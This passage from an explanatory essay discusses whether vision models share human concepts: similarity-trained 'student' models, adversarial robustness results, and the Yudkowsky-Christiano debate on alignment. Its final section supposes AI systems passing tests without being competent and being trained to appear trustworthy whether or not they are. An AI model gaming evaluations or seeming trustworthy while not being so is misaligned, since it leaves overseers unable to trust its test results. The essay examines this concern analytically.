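where p is the teacher's share and q is the student's. Here it comes to 0.77, and it reaches zero only when all the shares agree.

The team then collected new odd-one-out judgements at three levels of detail. Guessing would match people's majority answer 33% of the time.

| What the triplets test | Models before | Models after | One person against the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
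| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| The boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the new training, ViT-L, a transformer trained on labels, had already scored 94% on category boundaries, yet its score on the broad comparisons nearly doubled afterwards. Its original training had evidently taught it to tell categories apart but very little about how they relate. In the smaller ViT-B, the numbers representing lizards had been close to those for some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. After the new training, they were closer to those for other animals.

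The models also became less certain on triplets that took people longer. On the broad comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) separately tested nine such students. They matched people's choices 57.9% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the models they started from. They were also somewhat better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects (a correlation of 0.40 instead of 0.35).

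#### Effects on robustness

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the students were better at ordinary tasks. When a model had to learn each category from a single labelled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also improved when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of a category. Every model improved on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Those photographs are unaltered, so we can't infer from the gain whether the students would resist an attacker's changes to the pixels.

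Part of the gain may come from the teacher's earlier training rather than the human judgements, since the students learned from a large and capable model. The team did have a control for at least the students' likeness to people. When a student disagreed with a comparison model that hadn't had the human-based training, every participant agreed more often with the student.

Making a model more like people in some other respect does not always help. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes a vision transformer trained to attend to the parts of a picture that people attend to. Its accuracy barely changed on ordinary, corrupted and unusual photographs. Perhaps similarity judgements help more because they carry information about how kinds relate, which is useful when a dragonfly appears in a new place. But this is only a guess, because the two projects differ in so many ways.

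#### Prediction and mechanism

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), object to a common inference from results like these, arguing that a model may predict people's answers well without producing them in a human-like way. BagNet matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet while ignoring how the parts of a picture fit together, so models can score well on the same test in quite different ways.

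The objection applies especially to the odd-one-out scores, because the students trained to imitate such answers. The gains on ImageNet-A are better evidence of a useful change, since nobody trained the students for that test, but they don't show that the students see as people do. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, likewise warn that human bias can distort how researchers interpret a machine's results. We may be too quick to assume that a machine succeeds by reasoning as we do, or that an unfamiliar error is a stupid one.

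The students aren't a perfect model of human concepts, and Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't allow for context. Robbins gives the example of a mug, which goes with other drinkware in a cupboard but wherever it fits in a removal box. Still, the results count against one reading of step 3, on which networks of this kind can't represent the relations that a concept involves. The students kept their architecture, and no one built a hierarchy of kinds into them. They had mainly lacked an incentive in training to learn those relations.

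### Can training remove the strange exceptions?

These errors also matter in the debate about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. As Davis remarks, a system needs a concept of the right thing in order to do it, even if the concept alone isn't enough.

In a 2018 comment on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's research plans, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, said he expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever boundary it learns. He meant special inputs that weren't in the training data and look typical of it, but that the model labels differently from how people intended. He doubted that anyone would have a competitive method without such exceptions by the time people tried to build human-level AI with machine learning. He also thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

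Christiano replied that the most likely explanation was that the networks had too little capacity. The smallest network that classifies all perturbations of natural images correctly is probably bigger than the smallest one that gets most of them right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

Christiano's prediction is about perturbations of natural images, while Yudkowsky's covers anything that a powerful intelligence could find. A classifier could therefore fulfil Christiano's prediction and still have other exceptions that such an intelligence could find.

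The evidence on capacity so far mostly favours Christiano. Very small networks learned nothing useful when Mądry and colleagues trained them against a full attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four more recent networks, all adversarially trained on ImageNet. The attack in the last column could change each pixel value by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps.

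| Network | Adjustable numbers | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The larger networks are more robust, but the training recipes also differ, and ResNet-101's was shorter. Even the best network misclassifies more than a third of the pictures after a change that people would hardly notice.

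#### Davis's reading

In 2024, Davis thought the exceptions might be removable. He considers a classifier robust if its answer changes only when a person's would, so he would assess it by the smallest changes that still mislead it. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network and allowed large changes to the images, the attack erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and part of an 8 to make a 3. The animal pictures that Gaziv and colleagues altered using robust networks misled people as well. Davis took these results as a clue that better methods, perhaps with more computation, could deal with most adversarial examples.

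He qualifies this by calling his own eyes inexpert and noting that some of the altered digits still contain meaningless specks. He also warns that a function that is right almost all the time on natural inputs can't safely guide an enormous search through unnatural ones.

One reader of the essay objected that adversarial training only treats symptoms. The method needs a list of permitted changes and a correct label for each result. Researchers can assume that a tiny change to a photograph doesn't alter its correct label, but nobody has a comparable rule for whether a situation is good. Another reader doubted that categories such as "profitable business plan" have boundaries smooth enough for any robust classifier to exist. But a classifier's failure to find a boundary doesn't show that none exists.

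#### A search for disagreements

Reznik and colleagues have since tested robust networks on images far from any photograph. They took the four networks in the table two at a time and assigned each a different label, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input of an image generator until each network gave its own label a high score, trying 22 images a round for at most 500 rounds. This produced 1,008 pictures. For each picture, ten of the sixty participants chose between the two labels.

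The networks' answers matched people's between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance. The average over the four networks has to be 50%, because the two networks each picture was made for always disagree about it, so a person's answer matches exactly one of them. But the individual scores could have differed, and no network stood out. A network whose boundaries matched people's would have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored lower. The scores stayed near 50% even on pictures that all ten people labelled alike.

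A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in the search. They agreed with individual people on 67.3% of the judgements, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. The choice of pictures still puts the networks at a disadvantage, because two similar networks had already disagreed on every picture. The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. The gap between networks and people would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. Among the 17, neither the more robust networks nor the larger ones were reliably closer to people.

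This doesn't contradict Gaziv and colleagues, who stayed within a limited distance of real photographs. As Reznik and colleagues point out, adversarial training directly constrains a network only near its training pictures. Reznik and colleagues' result therefore doesn't affect Christiano's prediction, but it somewhat supports Yudkowsky's, since a fairly modest search found many pictures to which robust networks respond differently from people. These pictures aren't quite the exceptions he described, because some don't look natural.

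### What passing a test tells us

The same errors also appeared in a 2026 argument about trust. We can't test a person in every situation, so we infer a lot from a few results. We are fairly good at this because other people's abilities are related in much the same way as our own. Someone who passes the bar exam, for example, probably knows the other things a lawyer needs to know. Adversarial examples suggest that AI systems sort the world by "alien concepts", which can match ours throughout a test and then differ unexpectedly elsewhere. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of trustworthiness for an AI system than for a person.

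Suppose half of all candidates are competent, and 90% of the competent ones and 10% of the incompetent ones pass a test. A candidate who passes then has a 90% chance of being competent. Now suppose 60% of incompetent AI systems pass, perhaps because they trained on very similar questions. An AI system that passes then has only a 60% chance of being competent. These numbers are invented, but the argument holds as long as incompetent candidates pass more often when they are AI systems. Training on human approval could have the same effect, since it rewards a system for appearing trustworthy whether or not it is.

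One objection is that adversarial examples may come from differences in sensory processing rather than from alien concepts. That would be better news, because engineers might be able to replace the faulty encoder and keep the rest of the model. But until someone does this, the distinction makes little difference to the person testing the model, who can't predict its errors from its successes in either case.
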